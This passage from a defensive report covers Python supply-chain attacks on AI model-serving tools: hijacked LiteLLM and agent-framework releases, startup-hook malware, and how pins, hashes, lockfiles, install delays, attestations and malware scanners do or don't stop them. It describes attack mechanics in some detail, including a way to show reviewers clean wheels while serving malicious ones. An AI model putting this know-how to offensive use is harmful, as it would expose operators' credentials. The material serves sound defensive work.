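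The official LiteLLM Docker image was safe in March because it used pinned dependencies. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in October the tags `latest`, `main-latest` and `main-stable` all pointed to malicious images. An operator who had switched to the image after March because it seemed safer could therefore have been infected.

Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that the security company Wiz estimated about 49,000 downloads. That is roughly 470 a minute, well below the rate in March. More people may have been pinning versions by October, but it's impossible to tell without LiteLLM's total downloads for that month.

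Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was using stolen Amazon credentials to check which AI models the accounts could use. Criminals use such accounts to run models at the victim's expense. Replacing keys the next morning would have been too late for some victims.

### How the code runs in a server that never imports LiteLLM

Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, found three added files in all seven wheels of the release. One was a program that stole credentials. The other two were startup hooks, `cook.pth` and `sitecustomize.py`. Suppose an operator had run `mlflow models serve` that day on a model whose packages needed LiteLLM:

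1. pip chooses LiteLLM 1.107.0 as the newest permitted version and unpacks the wheel into site-packages. No code from the wheel runs yet.
2. MLflow starts Python in the new environment to launch the web server.
3. Before running the server, Python's site module reads `cook.pth`. This 12-byte file does nothing except import the stealer, which runs with the server's permissions and environment variables.
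4. The site module imports `sitecustomize.py`, which starts a background program. Every hour this program runs the stealer again, then downloads and runs new code from an address that the attacker can change.
5. Python runs the server, which loads the model.

The theft is under way before the model loads, so it makes no difference whether the model uses LiteLLM.

A hook takes effect the next time Python starts, so it does not run in the pip process that unpacks the wheel, which has already started. PyPI's report nevertheless describes the March malware as running "on install", and FutureSearch says that 1.82.8 ran during `pip install` itself. The next start may come seconds later, for example when pip launches another Python process to build a source distribution. During an image build, any later step that uses Python would run the hook on the build machine. Without such a step, the hook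 first runs when a container starts.

Singh writes that the hooks run when any Python process starts on the machine. If pip installed LiteLLM into a virtual environment, they run only when a process that uses that environment starts, though the stealer can still read files outside it.

Singh found the three files in the wheels but in no public commit, so a reviewer who checked LiteLLM's public code would have found nothing wrong. The source distribution also lacked the files. Its only trace of the attack was an extra line in a build configuration file that told the build tool to include a folder named `cook`. Four other files also differed from the public code, but the same differences appear in genuine LiteLLM releases, so a simple comparison would have raised false alarms along with the real one.

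### Mistral and Microsoft packages

Attackers hijacked other AI packages in 2026. On May 11 they published a malicious version of `mistralai`, the French AI company Mistral's library for calling its models, as part of a campaign that also hit more than 170 JavaScript packages. The malicious code ran when a program imported the library. LiteLLM's developers told users that LiteLLM was unaffected because it contacts Mistral's service directly, without importing the package.

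In November the target was agent-framework, a Microsoft package for building AI agents. According to Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes*, the malicious releases were available from 20:35 to about 21:20 UTC on November 17. Like the LiteLLM release of October, they ran every time Python started. They searched for credentials for Microsoft's Azure cloud and for automated builds. The second release also targeted a token that GitHub's build system issues to let a build prove its identity to other services.

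agent-framework is downloaded about 190,000 times a month, which is normally about 200 times in 45 minutes. Even if all of those downloads were of a malicious release, the attack was far smaller than either attack on LiteLLM. But an attacker can use a stolen build credential to hijack another package, as happened after the attack on Trivy, so the number of downloads may understate the harm.

### Which of these would a serving tool have installed?

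A serving tool can install a hijacked release only if the model's requirements allow that version and the installation happens while the release is available. The table shows what pip would have done with different requirements lists at noon UTC on March 24, when both malicious LiteLLM releases were on PyPI.

| The model's list contains | What pip installs | Does the malicious code run? |
|---|---|---|
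| `litellm==1.82.6` | The genuine 1.82.6 | No |
| `litellm`, with no version | 1.82.8 | Yes, at the next Python start |
| `litellm>=1.80` | 1.82.8 | Yes, at the next Python start |
| An exact version of another package, which accepts any LiteLLM | That package and LiteLLM 1.82.8 | Yes, at the next Python start |
| `litellm==1.82.7` | 1.82.7 | Only if something imports the proxy |

The fourth row is the most likely case for an MLflow model, because MLflow's automatic list would usually pin LiteLLM if the model used it directly, but not if it was only a dependency of another package.

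FutureSearch examined the 2,337 PyPI packages that directly depended on LiteLLM, using their requirements at the time of the attack. Only 283 excluded the malicious releases. Another 1,671 set no version constraint, and the remaining 383 or so presumably had constraints that still allowed the malicious releases. The study left out packages that depend on LiteLLM only through another package, so the total number of exposed packages was higher.

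Snyk lists DSPy, a library for building programs around language models, and MLflow itself among the projects that hurried to exclude the malicious versions. A model's list could pin DSPy to an exact version and still bring in LiteLLM 1.82.8. MLflow's inclusion doesn't mean every MLflow model was exposed, since LiteLLM isn't among the 28 packages counted for the three-line scikit-learn list.

The case in the last row would be rare, because a model's author would have had to save the model during the attack, with the malicious version already on their machine. Anyone who tried to serve that model after PyPI had removed the release would get an error instead of the malware.

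A team's risk depends on when it installs packages. Suppose the two invented teams from earlier both use LiteLLM and agent-framework without pinning their versions. The three attacks of March, October and November lasted about five hours in total. The team that builds one image a week at a random time would have had about a 3% chance of building during one of them. The team that starts twenty replicas a day, each with a fresh installation, would have had about four infected replicas on average.

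### Has anyone attacked operators through a model's package list?

As of early December 2026, no publicly documented attack appears to have reached its victims through the package list of a published model. In the incidents above, people or tools requested a package directly or received it as a dependency of other software. There is also no known case of someone exploiting the MLflow flaw CVE-2025-15379 against a real operator.

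The closest documented case happened on McMahon's laptop and involved a tool's dependencies rather than a model's. Cursor started the tool, `uvx` installed its dependencies without anyone reviewing the list, and the hijacked LiteLLM arrived as a transitive dependency. `mlflow models serve` installs the packages a model declares in much the same way.

The lack of known cases is some evidence that attackers do not commonly use hostile package lists. Security companies look for malicious models and publish what they find, so they would probably have reported a large campaign. Attackers also have little reason to use such lists. A malicious author can often put the code in a pickle instead, and an attacker who hijacks a popular package can reach tens of thousands of machines in two hours, far more than most models would.

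It is weaker evidence about hijacked packages that model publishers listed in good faith. PyPI's download counts don't show the reason for a download. If a serving tool fetched LiteLLM 1.107.0 for a model, that download is among the 49,000, but the count doesn't distinguish it from the others. The operator might not know about it either if the replica that installed the package has since shut down.

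Victims also rarely come forward. The October attack was well publicized, and the release was downloaded about 49,000 times. When Martin's article appeared five days after the attack, someone was already trying stolen credentials, but no organization had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the release. A quieter method could therefore have victims even if none have been named.

A targeted attack would be the hardest to detect. An attacker could publish a model that suited one company's needs and add to the model's list of required packages a web address that served malicious code only to that company. Few outsiders would install the malicious version, and the company might never connect a later theft of credentials with a model that worked as expected.

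## What do version pins, lockfiles and hashes guarantee?

A version pin makes pip ignore every other version of a package, so an operator who had pinned the exact version of every package before March 24, 2026 would not have installed either of that day's malicious LiteLLM releases. Pip also needs a recorded hash to check that the file it downloads for the pinned version is the expected one. Neither pins nor hashes help if the recorded package was already malicious, because pip will install that same package every time.

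### One list, written four ways

Suppose a model needs only scikit-learn. That package needs numpy, scipy, joblib and threadpoolctl, so pip installs five packages in all. The author could write a single line:

```
scikit-learn
```

pip then installs the newest permitted release of all five. Anyone who hijacks one of the five projects can publish a new version, and operators who install the model afterward will probably get it.

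The author can pin the package that the model uses directly:

```
scikit-learn==1.3.2
```

Pinning scikit-learn to version 1.3.2 prevents a new scikit-learn release from affecting the installation, but pip still chooses the versions of scikit-learn's four dependencies at install time. scikit-learn 1.3.2 sets only a minimum version for joblib, so pip would still install a hijacked joblib release.

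To prevent that, the author can pin the whole tree. The versions here come from an example in MLflow's documentation:

```
scikit-learn==1.3.2
joblib==1.3.2
numpy==1.24.3
scipy==1.11.4
threadpoolctl==3.2.0
```

New releases of the five packages no longer affect the install, but an attacker can still change which file pip installs for a pinned version. PyPI doesn't let anyone replace an uploaded file, but it does allow new files to be added to an existing release. Someone with a stolen upload token might add a second wheel to joblib 1.3.2 with a higher build number in its name, and pip would rank it above the original. An attacker who controls a mirror, or the server in an `--index-url` line, has an easier job because that server can return any file as joblib 1.3.2.

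The last version of the list adds a hash to every line:

```
scikit-learn==1.3.2 --hash=sha256:<digest>
joblib==1.3.2 --hash=sha256:<digest>
numpy==1.24.3 --hash=sha256:<digest>
scipy==1.11.4 --hash=sha256:<digest>
threadpoolctl==3.2.0 --hash=sha256:<digest>
```

A SHA-256 digest is a 64-character string computed from every byte of a file. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same digest, so when pip checks a file against a list of digests, it doesn't matter which server the file comes from or who controls it. An attacker can still make the installation fail by withholding the right file, but to get different code installed, they have to change the list or find something that pip fetches without checking the list.

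### pip's hash-checking mode

By default, pip does not check for remote tampering, according to pip's *Secure installs*. Either the `--require-hashes` option or a single `--hash` anywhere in the requirements list turns on hash-checking mode for the whole installation. Every package, including transitive dependencies, then needs an exact version and at least one hash, and pip stops if either is missing.

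Requiring pip to check every package is strict, but checking only some would give little protection. If pip checked four packages but not a fifth, the fifth could alter the other four as soon as its code ran.

The rule also catches some misspelled package names. If someone adds `scikit-lern==1.3.2` to a hashed list by hand, pip stops because the line has no hash. However, pip then prints the hash of the file it downloaded and suggests adding it to the list, so an author in a hurry can still paste in the hash of an attacker's package.

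Hash checking sometimes rejects a valid requirements list. Lightrun's *`--require-hashes` does not correctly handle pinned package with extras* reproduces a bug report in which the list pinned `requests[security]==2.24.0`, the requests package with some optional dependencies. Another package required plain `requests<3`. pip 21.0.1 didn't count the pinned line as meeting that requirement and stopped the installation. The report is old, but MLflow rebuilds a model's environment with the model author's version of pip, so an operator can still run into old bugs.

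Source distributions leave a larger gap. A hash fixes the contents of a source distribution, including the names of its build tools. But pip installs those tools separately, and the hashes in the list don't cover them. If the package asks for `setuptools>=61`, pip gets whichever setuptools is newest that day and runs it. The build then produces a wheel whose hash nobody has recorded.

For this reason, pip's developers recommend combining the first option with `--only-binary :all:`, which makes pip refuse source distributions. pip then can't install a package that has no suitable wheel unless somebody builds one beforehand and records its hash.

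Few people would write such a list by hand. MLflow's *Secure Installs* recommends `pip-compile --generate-hashes`, which takes a short list of direct dependencies and writes out the full dependency tree with hashes. That advice is for people installing MLflow itself, and MLflow doesn't follow it when it writes the list for a model.

### uv.lock, pylock.toml and conda's lockfiles

A fully pinned requirements file works as a lockfile, though hashes are optional. Newer lockfile formats routinely include them.

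According to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *How to pin dependencies with hashes in uv*, the installer uv by default records a SHA-256 hash for every wheel and source distribution of each package in its lockfile, uv.lock, and `uv sync` fails if a download doesn't match its hash. Other tools can't use the uv.lock format.

uv also updates the lockfile automatically if it no longer fits pyproject.toml, the file that lists a project's direct dependencies. If someone adds a package to pyproject.toml and leaves uv.lock alone, a plain `uv sync` will look the package up, record its hashes and install it. Astral documents two options that prevent this. With `--locked`, uv stops with an error if the lockfile is out of date, and with `--frozen` it uses the lockfile without checking. An operator who restores somebody else's environment by hand should use one of them, preferably `--locked`, which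 at least reveals that the files disagree.

The standard PEP 751 defines pylock.toml, a lockfile for any Python installer, and requires it to include hashes for package files. Support is partial in 2026. uv can export its lockfile to the format and use it in `uv pip`, and pip has had an experimental `pip lock` command since version 25.1. But Astral keeps uv.lock for projects that uv manages because pylock.toml can't express everything that uv does. While the standard was still a draft, one of uv's developers described plans in the forum discussion *PEP 751* to support it as an alternative to requirements.txt but not to uv.lock, partly because uv.lock records all of a project's optional dependencies and lets users choose among them at installation.

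Conda's basic lockfile is an "explicit" list of the web addresses of all conda package files, with hashes if the user asks for them. It leaves out packages installed by pip, which for most MLflow models is nearly everything. Separate tools, conda-lock and Pixi, write lockfiles that can cover both kinds of package. MLflow's conda.yaml is not a lockfile. MLflow pins Python to an exact version in it but sets only a maximum version for pip, because new pip releases take a while to reach conda-forge.

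### What MLflow records with a model

MLflow can produce a model's dependency list in three ways. By default, it pins only direct dependencies and writes no hashes, as in the second list in the scikit-learn example.

An author can set `MLFLOW_LOCK_MODEL_DEPENDENCIES=true` to add the versions of transitive dependencies to the list. MLflow then passes the list to `uv pip compile`, which works out the full tree. This command can write hashes, but MLflow calls it without `--generate-hashes`, so the result is the third list, not the fourth. rules_python, which adds Python support to the build tool Bazel, has a similar locking feature that generates hashes by default (`generate_hashes=True`).

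MLflow can also leave the requirements unlocked when an author has turned locking on. If uv isn't installed, MLflow skips the step and records this only in its debug log. If uv runs but can't find a workable set of versions, MLflow prints a warning and saves the ordinary list. If the author supplies a complete conda environment, MLflow doesn't try to lock it. According to MLflow's documentation, the locking setting has been available since 2.16.0, but the MLflow 2.17.2 source doesn't import the variable where the current code does. An author on a 2.x release may therefore set it and get neither locking nor a message. An author can reliably check whether MLflow locked the list by looking for the comment `# Locked requirements` in requirements.txt.

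The third way, still experimental, is for authors who manage their project with uv. MLflow 3.11.1 introduced it, according to the release notes in *pypi mlflow 3.11.1*. If uv.lock and pyproject.toml are in the folder where the author saves the model, MLflow runs `uv export` to turn the lockfile into requirements.txt. It also copies uv.lock and pyproject.toml into the model's folder so that `uv sync` can restore the environment later.

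Hashes survive in the copied uv.lock, unless the author has told MLflow not to save the file. They probably don't survive in requirements.txt. `uv export` was designed to write hashes, according to the description of the change in uv's *Projects* (2024), but it has an option to leave them out. MLflow seems to use that option, because a later step in its code merges exported lines such as `torch==2.7.1+cu128` with lines from elsewhere, and it can only merge lines without a `--hash`.

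The difference matters because pip can't read uv.lock. By default, `mlflow models serve` installs from requirements.txt with pip, so the hashes in the model's uv.lock go unused. Astral's *Exporting a lockfile* advises against keeping both files. A model's reviewer might read one while the serving tool installs from the other.

Restoring with `uv sync` also had a fault until recently. For projects set up as packages, it tried to install the project's source code, which MLflow does not necessarily copy along with the lockfile. MLflow 3.18.0, released on November 4, fixed this, according to Releasebot's *MLflow Release Notes* (2026).

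| How the author saves the model | Versions in requirements.txt | Hashes in requirements.txt | Hashes elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Direct dependencies | No | No |
| `MLFLOW_LOCK_MODEL_DEPENDENCIES` | Direct and transitive | No | No |
| uv project | Direct and transitive | Probably not | In uv.lock, which pip ignores |
| Author supplies a hashed list | Whatever the author wrote | Yes | No |

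The method in the last row is the only one that provides hashes that pip will check. MLflow keeps the hashed lines unchanged, but the author has to supply the entire list. Adding one hashed package to the list that MLflow inferred turns on hash checking for all the others, and the installation fails. A fully hashed list that omits MLflow also fails, because MLflow adds itself without a hash. This happens even if the list includes mlflow-skinny, the smaller version of the package, because the code recognizes mlflow-skinny only on lines without hashes. Turning on locking would probably strip the hashes, since uv rewrites the list without them.

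Even a complete list of package hashes doesn't cover the whole installation, because MLflow first installs the pip, setuptools and wheel entries in python_env.yaml, which have no hashes. The copy of pip that checks the other packages has therefore not been checked against a hash itself. Setting `PIP_REQUIRE_HASHES=1` turns on hash checking for every pip command, but it would make MLflow's first step fail.

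### How many models have pinned or hashed lists?

An MLflow model saved with the default settings has no hashes and no pins on transitive dependencies, so MLflow users have hashes only if they add them themselves. Probably few do, given how many ways there are to get it wrong.

Figures from the LiteLLM attack of March 2026 give a rough idea of how often people pin versions. PyPI's staff estimated that 40–50% of installations were unpinned, and FutureSearch found that about 71% of the packages that directly depend on LiteLLM set no version condition. Neither figure is about model authors, and the second overstates the problem. Library maintainers have good reason to leave versions open, because pip can't install two libraries together if they require different versions of a third.

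A requirements file can leave out hashes that were available when it was made. One such file on Hugging Face begins with the command that produced it, `uv export --format requirements-txt --no-hashes`, followed by exact versions such as `aiohttp==3.11.11`. The command exports from a uv.lock, and the `--no-hashes` option drops the hashes. One file can't show how common this is, but the choice is understandable because a single package without a hash would otherwise stop the whole installation.

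### One version can be many files

A compiled package such as numpy needs a different wheel for each operating system, type of processor and, usually, version of Python, and each wheel has its own hash. For example, the requirements file of Skia, a graphics library, lists several hashes for the package MarkupSafe, with a comment identifying them as the hashes for Linux, Intel Macs and M1 Macs. If an author records only the hash of the wheel for their own Mac, Linux servers can't install the package from that list. uv.lock avoids this by recording the hashes of all the files.

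A version pin such as `torch==2.7.1` fixes the PyTorch release but not the build. PyTorch's developers publish separate builds of each release for different versions of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on its GPUs, and mark them with labels such as `+cu128`. Under Python's version rules, the pin matches a build with any label or none.

If MLflow's list contains both `torch==2.7.1+cu128` and `torch==2.7.1`, MLflow drops the version with the `+cu128` label and keeps the plain one, because PyPI can supply it. This makes the model easier to install, but the operator may run a build that the author never tried. If the list included a hash of the author's build, the installer would reject the file from PyPI, revealing the substitution.

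### A lock keeps whatever was there when somebody made it

Suppose an author saved a model at noon UTC on March 24 with MLflow's locking on, and one of the model's packages needed LiteLLM. uv would have looked up the current versions and could have written `litellm==1.82.8` into the list, even if the author's own machine had a clean version. MLflow's documentation mentions, as a matter of reproducibility, that the locked versions may not match the installed ones because the setting works out versions afresh when the author saves the model. This also affects security, because locking can introduce a hijacked release that the author has never run. The uv project route doesn't have this problem because it uses versions that the author locked earlier.

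A company mirror that had kept a copy of the release could have kept supplying it after PyPI removed it, and the copy would have passed a hash check because the file was unchanged.

A lockfile also preserves accidental flaws. When a package's developers fix a serious flaw, a model with an open list gets the repaired version at its next installation, but a locked model keeps the flawed one. appenv's *Locking Behavior* explains that a lockfile counts as outdated when pyproject.toml has changed, not when a package has a newer release, so uv won't prompt anyone to update. Somebody has to check the locked versions for flaws, which uv now has an `audit` command to do, and then make a new lockfile.

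Judging by MLflow's code, `mlflow models update-pip-requirements`, the command for changing package versions in a saved model, can't handle a locked list. It tries to read every line as an ordinary package requirement, so it would fail on the comments that MLflow adds when it locks a list, and on lines with hashes. To change a version, the model's author would have to save the model again, and an operator who only has the finished model would have to edit its files by hand.

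Locking everything has little downside for a team that rebuilds its models every month, but a team that saves a model once and serves it for three years will be running three-year-old packages by the end.

### Hashes from a hostile author

A matching hash shows that a file is the same one that somebody recorded earlier, but not that the file is safe. An attacker who publishes a model can build a malicious wheel, compute its digest and publish a requirements file that passes every check in pip's hash-checking mode.

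A malicious model author can use hashes to get past a review. A line in a requirements file may carry several hashes, so that one list works on several platforms, and pip accepts a file that matches any of them. An attacker who runs their own index can list the hashes of a clean wheel and a malicious one, then send the clean wheel to the reviewer and the malicious one to the production servers. An operator who reviews packages should therefore discard the author's hashes and record those of the files actually reviewed.

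The list also covers only packages. HiddenLayer's *SAI Security Advisory* (2026) describes CVE-2026-79721, a flaw that the security company published on September 8. In its demonstration, the model's main settings file, MLmodel, names a Python file in the model's own folder as the code that loads the model. When a program calls `mlflow.pyfunc.load_model`, MLflow imports that file, which runs it. Hashing every package would not have prevented this, because the file is not part of any package.

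Finally, the installer checks a file's hash when installing it. A package that passes this check can still download more code when it runs, as the backdoor in LiteLLM 1.107.0 did.

### Which attacks do they stop?

The table assumes that pip installs from the list and that the operator uses wheels only.

| Attack | Every version pinned | Every file hashed as well |
|---|---|---|
| Typosquatting: the author listed the wrong name | No protection | No protection if the author hashed the wrong package |
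| Dependency confusion with a higher version | Stops it | Stops it |
| Dependency confusion with a copied version | No protection | Stops it, if the hash is the genuine file's |
| Hijacked release newer than the list | Stops it | Stops it |
| Malicious file added to a release on the list | No protection | Stops it |
| Hijacked release already on the list | Preserves it | Preserves it |
| Hostile author | No protection | No protection |

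Pinning every version provides most of the protection against hijacked releases. In the Ultralytics, LiteLLM and agent-framework incidents, the attackers all published under new version numbers, so pinning every package to an earlier version would have blocked their releases without hashes. MLflow's default pins omit transitive dependencies (packages that other packages require), so an author who will make only one change would probably gain more protection by pinning those than by adding hashes.

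The torchtriton attack is the main argument for using hashes. The attacker most likely copied the exact version number that PyTorch's nightly build required, so pip would have installed the malicious file even from a fully pinned list. If the list had also included the genuine file's hash, pip would either have chosen the genuine file from PyTorch's index or downloaded the malicious one from PyPI, found that its hash didn't match and stopped.

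But somebody would have had to record that hash from the genuine file. People install nightly builds to get the newest code, and a build published on December 30 can't appear in a lockfile written before December 25. An author who locked that build the day it came out would have looked up torchtriton while the malicious copy was on PyPI, and could have recorded the attacker's hash. A hash saved before December 25 would have helped only if PyTorch's developers hadn't rebuilt torchtriton since then.

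## What can an operator do besides pinning?

A lockfile with hashes gives an operator the same files at every installation, even if one of them was malicious from the start. To lower that risk, the operator has to decide which packages to accept, where to get them, how soon to trust a new release, and what the packages' code can access when it runs.

### Write a new list and build one image from it

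Nothing obliges an operator to install from the author's list. They can treat it as a description of what the model needs and make their own:

1. Read requirements.txt, conda.yaml and python_env.yaml as plain text, and copy only the package names and versions into a new file. This leaves out index options, web addresses and file paths.
2. Have an installer choose versions for the whole dependency tree once and record them with hashes. The command `uv pip compile` can do this. With `--only-binary :all:` it considers only wheels, so no build code runs.
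3. Review the result.
4. Build an image from the new list.
5. Start the server in that image with installation turned off. For MLflow this means `mlflow models serve --env-manager local`, and for TorchServe it means leaving `install_py_dep_per_model` off.

`mlflow models build-docker` is the wrong tool for the fourth step because it installs the packages declared in the model author's files. The operator needs to write a short Dockerfile instead.

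The review has to come after the installer has chosen versions, because a malicious version may not exist before then. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration by the security company SafeDep, in which a script required a package without giving a version. When someone reviewed the script, the package was harmless or didn't exist yet. The attacker could publish a malicious version later, and uv would install it the next time the script ran.

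A small team can't read all of numpy's code, but it can compare the new package list with the previous one, find out why each new package is there, and list the files in each wheel. Listing the files would have exposed the October LiteLLM release, whose wheels contained both a .pth file and a sitecustomize.py. Some genuine packages also install .pth files, so finding one is a reason to inspect it, not proof of an attack.

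For a team of three, the first model might take a day and each later rebuild an hour or two. The team also has to keep updating the packages in its image, because nobody else will do it.

### Restrict where packages come from

An operator can run a private index that holds only approved packages. pip then can't install a misspelled package or a release that an attacker published an hour ago, because neither is on the index.

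On Databricks, an administrator can set a private repository as the default for a whole workspace, and Model Serving uses it when building a model's environment. If a package is missing from the repository, the build fails until somebody adds it. Databricks' `add_libraries_to_model` function stores all of a model's dependencies as wheels alongside the model. If the operator has reviewed those wheels, storing them this way serves much the same purpose as an approved index.

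Amazon's container for running Ray Serve on SageMaker installs from a private CodeArtifact repository if the operator sets the variable `CA_REPOSITORY_ARN`. According to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI Deployment*, the container exits if it can't look up that repository instead of falling back to PyPI, so an outage can stop new servers from starting. Forgetting the variable is more dangerous, because Amazon's installer code for SageMaker then uses pip's normal index. A typo in the variable's name would therefore remove the protection without any warning.

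A private index doesn't make it safe to keep the author's file, since an `--index-url` line there would override it.

Many companies run a pass-through mirror, which fetches any package from PyPI the first time someone requests it. This gives little protection, because everything on PyPI is available through the mirror. If a model lists a typosquatted package, the mirror downloads it and serves it to pip, as it would have done with LiteLLM 1.82.8 on March 24. The mirror does give the operator a record of the company's downloads and one place to block a bad version, but these help mostly after an attack.

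Maintaining an approved index is a lot of work for a small team, since the three-line scikit-learn list alone requires at least 28 packages and somebody has to approve every update. A team with only a few models can get most of the benefit from a folder of reviewed wheels, which pip can install from with `--no-index` and `--find-links`.

### Wait before accepting new releases

PyPI's staff usually remove malicious releases quickly, so an operator can avoid many of them by refusing anything published in the last few days. PyPI recommends such a delay and suggests three days in its examples. A seven-day delay looks like this:

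```
# pyproject.toml, for uv
[tool.uv]
exclude-newer = "P7D"

# pip.conf, for pip
[install]
uploaded-prior-to = P7D
```

According to *Package managers need to cool down* (2026), uv has accepted relative delays since version 0.9.17 and pip since 26.1. Poetry, another Python installer, has a similar setting. Conda doesn't have one yet, but Mamba, a compatible replacement, added one in August 2026.

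MLflow can make the pip setting ineffective without showing an error. It installs packages with the pip version that the model's author recorded, and pip ignores configuration settings it doesn't recognize. If the author recorded pip 24.0, which doesn't recognize this one, pip will install releases published that morning despite the operator's seven-day rule.

Private indexes cause a similar problem. uv needs each file's upload time to apply the delay, and Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *How to Protect Against Python Supply Chain Attacks with uv* warns that the delay has no effect on an index that doesn't supply those times. An operator can test this by requesting a package published the same day.

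**How long to wait.** The security engineer William Woodruff examined ten prominent supply-chain attacks. InfoQ's *Pip 26.1 Ships Dependency Cooldowns and Experimental Lockfile Support* (2026) reports that eight had an attack window of less than a week, and that waiting 14 days before installing new releases would have stopped all but one. The 2026 attacks on LiteLLM, telnyx and agent-framework each lasted under four hours, so a one-day delay would have stopped them.

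The malicious torchtriton package was on PyPI for about five days, so a seven-day delay would have kept it out, but a three-day delay would have started to let it in around December 28. The attack reached people who installed nightly builds, though, and they were unlikely to use a delay because it would have kept them from installing the current build.

Waiting doesn't help against an attack that stays hidden. InfoQ cites a backdoor in WordPress plugins that lay dormant for eight months. Toda and Mori mention a package that stole Amazon cloud credentials and remained available on PyPI from March 2021 until November 2024, with 37,100 downloads.

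Both installers use each file's upload time, so a malicious wheel that an attacker adds to an old release also counts as new. PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old, according to its *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026). PyPI's developers knew of no case of such abuse, and they ask users not to rely on the rule yet because they haven't defined it formally.

**Late security fixes.** A seven-day delay also holds back security fixes for seven days. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) measured how long Java projects took to adopt a fixed release. The median was 110.6 days for projects with no sign of Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, and 10.4 days for projects that had set it up to propose every new version. Careful projects are probably more likely to use Dependabot, so the tool may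 not explain the whole gap. An extra week matters much more to a team that updates every day than to one that rebuilds its models twice a year, where it makes little difference.

An operator can make exceptions to the delay for urgent fixes. Setting pip's delay to `P0D` for one command turns it off for everything that command installs, including dependencies. uv's `exclude-newer-package` is safer because it can exempt a single package.

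Other problems are less serious. *Dependency cooldown considered harmful* points out that a build which also checks for known flaws will fail for days, because the delay hides the fix that the check requires. *Add 4-day cooldown for uv dependency resolution* (Potiuk, 2026) records that when the workflow tool Apache Airflow adopted a four-day delay in March 2026, its developers had to accept an older version of one package because the version they required was too new. In *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages?*, Semgrep, a company that sells security tools, reports very little friction from a one-week delay.

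*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that delaying installation of a new release protects users only because other people install it first and get hacked. The March attack on LiteLLM supports this, since McMahon found the malware when it froze his laptop. If everyone had waited a week, he would have found it a week later, when everyone else was installing it too.

But plenty of malware is discovered without anyone falling victim to it first. Security companies scan new uploads, and Positive Technologies reported the two fake DeepSeek packages on the day they appeared. In the telnyx attack, reports from researchers whom PyPI trusts triggered an automatic quarantine. Scanners work just as well when nobody installs the package, and delaying installation gives them more time.

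*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that only 135 of 1,462 popular repositories with a Dependabot configuration had adopted its update delay by the end of April 2026. Dependabot has since made a three-day delay the default, so the number must be much higher now, and the scanners matter more.

The free-rider essay proposes that the index should hold every release for a few days while scanners examine it. Debian, a version of Linux, already makes packages wait two to ten days before they move from its unstable to its testing collection. A queue at PyPI would suit automatic installation well because it would protect operators who had never changed a setting. Until PyPI has one, operators can set their own delay. This takes a couple of lines of configuration and an occasional exception, which is less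 work than any other measure here.

### Check who published a file

A file uploaded through Trusted Publishing can carry an attestation, a signed statement that links the file's hash to the source repository and the automated workflow that published it. PEP 740 standardized these attestations for package indexes. An operator can check that the repository in the attestation is the one they expect.

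The check works best against a stolen upload token. If a project's releases normally have attestations and a new one doesn't, somebody may have bypassed the usual release process. In the Ultralytics attack, the missing attestations would have made the second pair of malicious releases look suspicious, because the attacker uploaded them with an old token. The check probably wouldn't have helped with LiteLLM in March. The project adopted Trusted Publishing only after the attack, so a release without an attestation would have looked normal.

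An attestation doesn't help if an attacker gets into the build system, as happened with LiteLLM 1.107.0, because the attestation would still be accurate. Attackers often start with the build system. According to Akamai, the March campaign began with an access token that the attackers had stolen through a misconfigured GitHub workflow in the Trivy project.

A hostile author can also set up Trusted Publishing for their own repository and get valid attestations. So the operator has to know which repository each package should come from, which is easy for numpy and harder for smmap.

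Pogorelec (2026), in *PyPI makes release attestations easier to find with new security tab*, describes new pages and warnings on PyPI that help developers check where a file came from. These help a person who is reviewing a list of packages, but not a server that installs packages with no one reviewing them. Not every project publishes attestations. For a small team, it makes sense to check them only for new packages and for those that had one before, which takes a few minutes per package.

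### Scan packages for malware

Researchers have built detectors that read a package's code and flag it if it looks malicious. In *One Detector Fits All*, Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025) trained a fast classifier on features such as suspicious function calls, then ran it on releases as they arrived at PyPI. In *Cutting the Gordian Knot*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) built PyGuard, a detector that combines known patterns of behavior with a language model. Toda and Mori's CHASE uses several language-model agents to decode hidden code and investigate the addresses it contacts.

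| Detector | Test packages | Malware detected | Harmless packages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montaruli and colleagues, looser setting | About 92,000 PyPI releases, spring 2025 | 83.3% | 0.853% |
| Montaruli and colleagues, stricter setting | The same | 42.6% | 0.088% |
| PyGuard | 4,757, about half of them malicious | 99.1% | 0.08% |
| CHASE | 3,000, of which 500 malicious | 98.4% | 0.08% |

The first two rows come from the most realistic test, which used everything that arrived during 37 days. The other two detectors were tested on sets full of known malware. PyGuard's detection rate fell to 94.1% on more recent packages.

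Most alarms can be false even when a detector rarely flags a harmless package, because there are so many harmless packages. Montaruli and colleagues' test contained 216 malicious releases and 91,608 harmless ones. At the looser setting:

- Real alarms: 83.3% of 216 is 180.
- False alarms: 0.853% of 91,608 is 781.
- Share of alarms that were real: 180 out of 961, or 18.7%.

The stricter setting raised that share to 53%, but the detector then missed 124 of the 216 malicious releases.

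An operator will usually see an even lower share of real alarms, because the established packages on most models' lists contain less malware than new uploads to PyPI. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 10,000 of the releases an operator considers is malicious and that the detector performs as well as CHASE did. It would then raise about one real alarm and eight false ones for every 10,000 releases.

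Montaruli and colleagues also tried their detector on 1,596 releases of packages that a large software company used. They chose a very sensitive setting and got 46 alarms in 37 days, all of them false, since nobody attacked those packages during the test. That is just over one a day, which a security engineer could check in a few minutes. But after a year of false alarms, the engineer might stop looking closely.

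Detectors also have blind spots that matter for model servers. CHASE reads setup.py, `__init__.py` and the Python files that `__init__.py` imports, so it could miss a .pth file like the one in LiteLLM 1.82.8. Of the 19 malicious packages that PyGuard missed in its main test, eight had no malicious code of their own but imported a package that did, so an operator has to scan the whole dependency tree.

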